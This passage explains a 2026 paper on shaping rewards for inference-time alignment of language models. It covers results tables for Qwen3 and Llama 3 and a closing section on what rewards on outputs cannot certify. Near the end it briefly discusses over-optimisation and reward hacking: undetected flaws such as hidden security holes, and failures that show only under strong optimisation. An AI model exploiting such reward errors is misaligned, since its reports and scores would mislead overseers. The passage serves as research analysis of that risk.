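*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) keeps the guidance strength fixed and redesigns the reward. It treats alignment as a game in which a designer first chooses a reward between 0 and B to maximise average user utility, and the language model then adopts the KL-penalised optimal policy for that reward. The best reward is B for every response whose user utility is above a threshold and 0 for every response below it. The threshold differs between prompts and equals the resulting policy's average utility on each prompt.

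The cap keeps the density ratio below exp(B/η). The threshold makes the reward nearly pass-or-fail. This also suits a base-value step, because exact base values then rank the next tokens in the same order as the optimum. In their experiments, Wang and colleagues smooth the threshold and estimate it from 10 base responses per prompt. The table gives average rewards for two 8-billion-parameter models.

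| Model and prompts | Base | ARGS | ARGS, shaped | Controlled decoding | Controlled decoding, shaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, conversations | 2.76 | 3.23 | 3.33 | 3.09 | 3.23 |
| Qwen3, Reddit-style questions | 2.95 | 3.26 | 3.40 | 3.10 | 3.37 |
| Llama 3, conversations | −0.24 | 1.87 | 2.04 | No gain over base | Not reported |
| Llama 3, Reddit-style questions | 1.62 | 2.97 | 3.29 | No gain over base | Not reported |

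In the table's second row, shaping nearly triples the gain from controlled decoding, from 0.15 to 0.42. Capping the reward without a threshold gave 2.96, almost the same as no guidance. But the same reward model guided and graded these responses, so the table can't show over-optimisation. GPT-4 rated the shaped version as better than or equal to the unshaped one in 66.8% of comparisons. Ties count as successes in that figure, so two equally good methods would also score above 50%.

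Some of the improvement may come from stronger guidance. In one of the paper's examples, a base model gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time, with utilities of 1 and 2. At λ = 1, replacing the utilities with rewards of 0 and 3 raises the neutral share from 23% to 69%. Keeping the original utilities and raising λ to 3 would give the same policy. With more than two responses, however, the threshold changes which ones guidance favours, and it adapts the strength of guidance to each prompt.

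### What a reward on outputs cannot certify

A reward model scores finished responses. If a response contains a flaw that the reward model can't detect, such as a subtle security hole in a program, the safe and unsafe versions get the same score, and neither guidance nor training on that score can make the safe version more likely relative to the unsafe one. More computation doesn't help, because even exact values measure only the given reward. Carey shows formally that if the unstated part of the designer's wishes could be anything at all, no strategy can assure good performance.

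Tests at weak guidance are also poor evidence about the effects of strong guidance. In the example with three kinds of response, a developer who tested only up to λ = 5 would have seen the true reward rise every time. *Embedded Agency* warns that the most adversarial failures are especially hard to observe at low levels of optimisation, because they appear only once the optimiser is powerful enough to produce them.

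Guidance leaves the base model's weights unchanged, so anyone who can sample from the model without the scorer gets its original behaviour. A high reward for guided text therefore doesn't guarantee anything about the base model. For the same reason, a developer can remove faulty guidance without retraining the model. To make the gain last without a scorer, the developer has to train the model on guided responses, and the trained model can then learn the reward's errors too.
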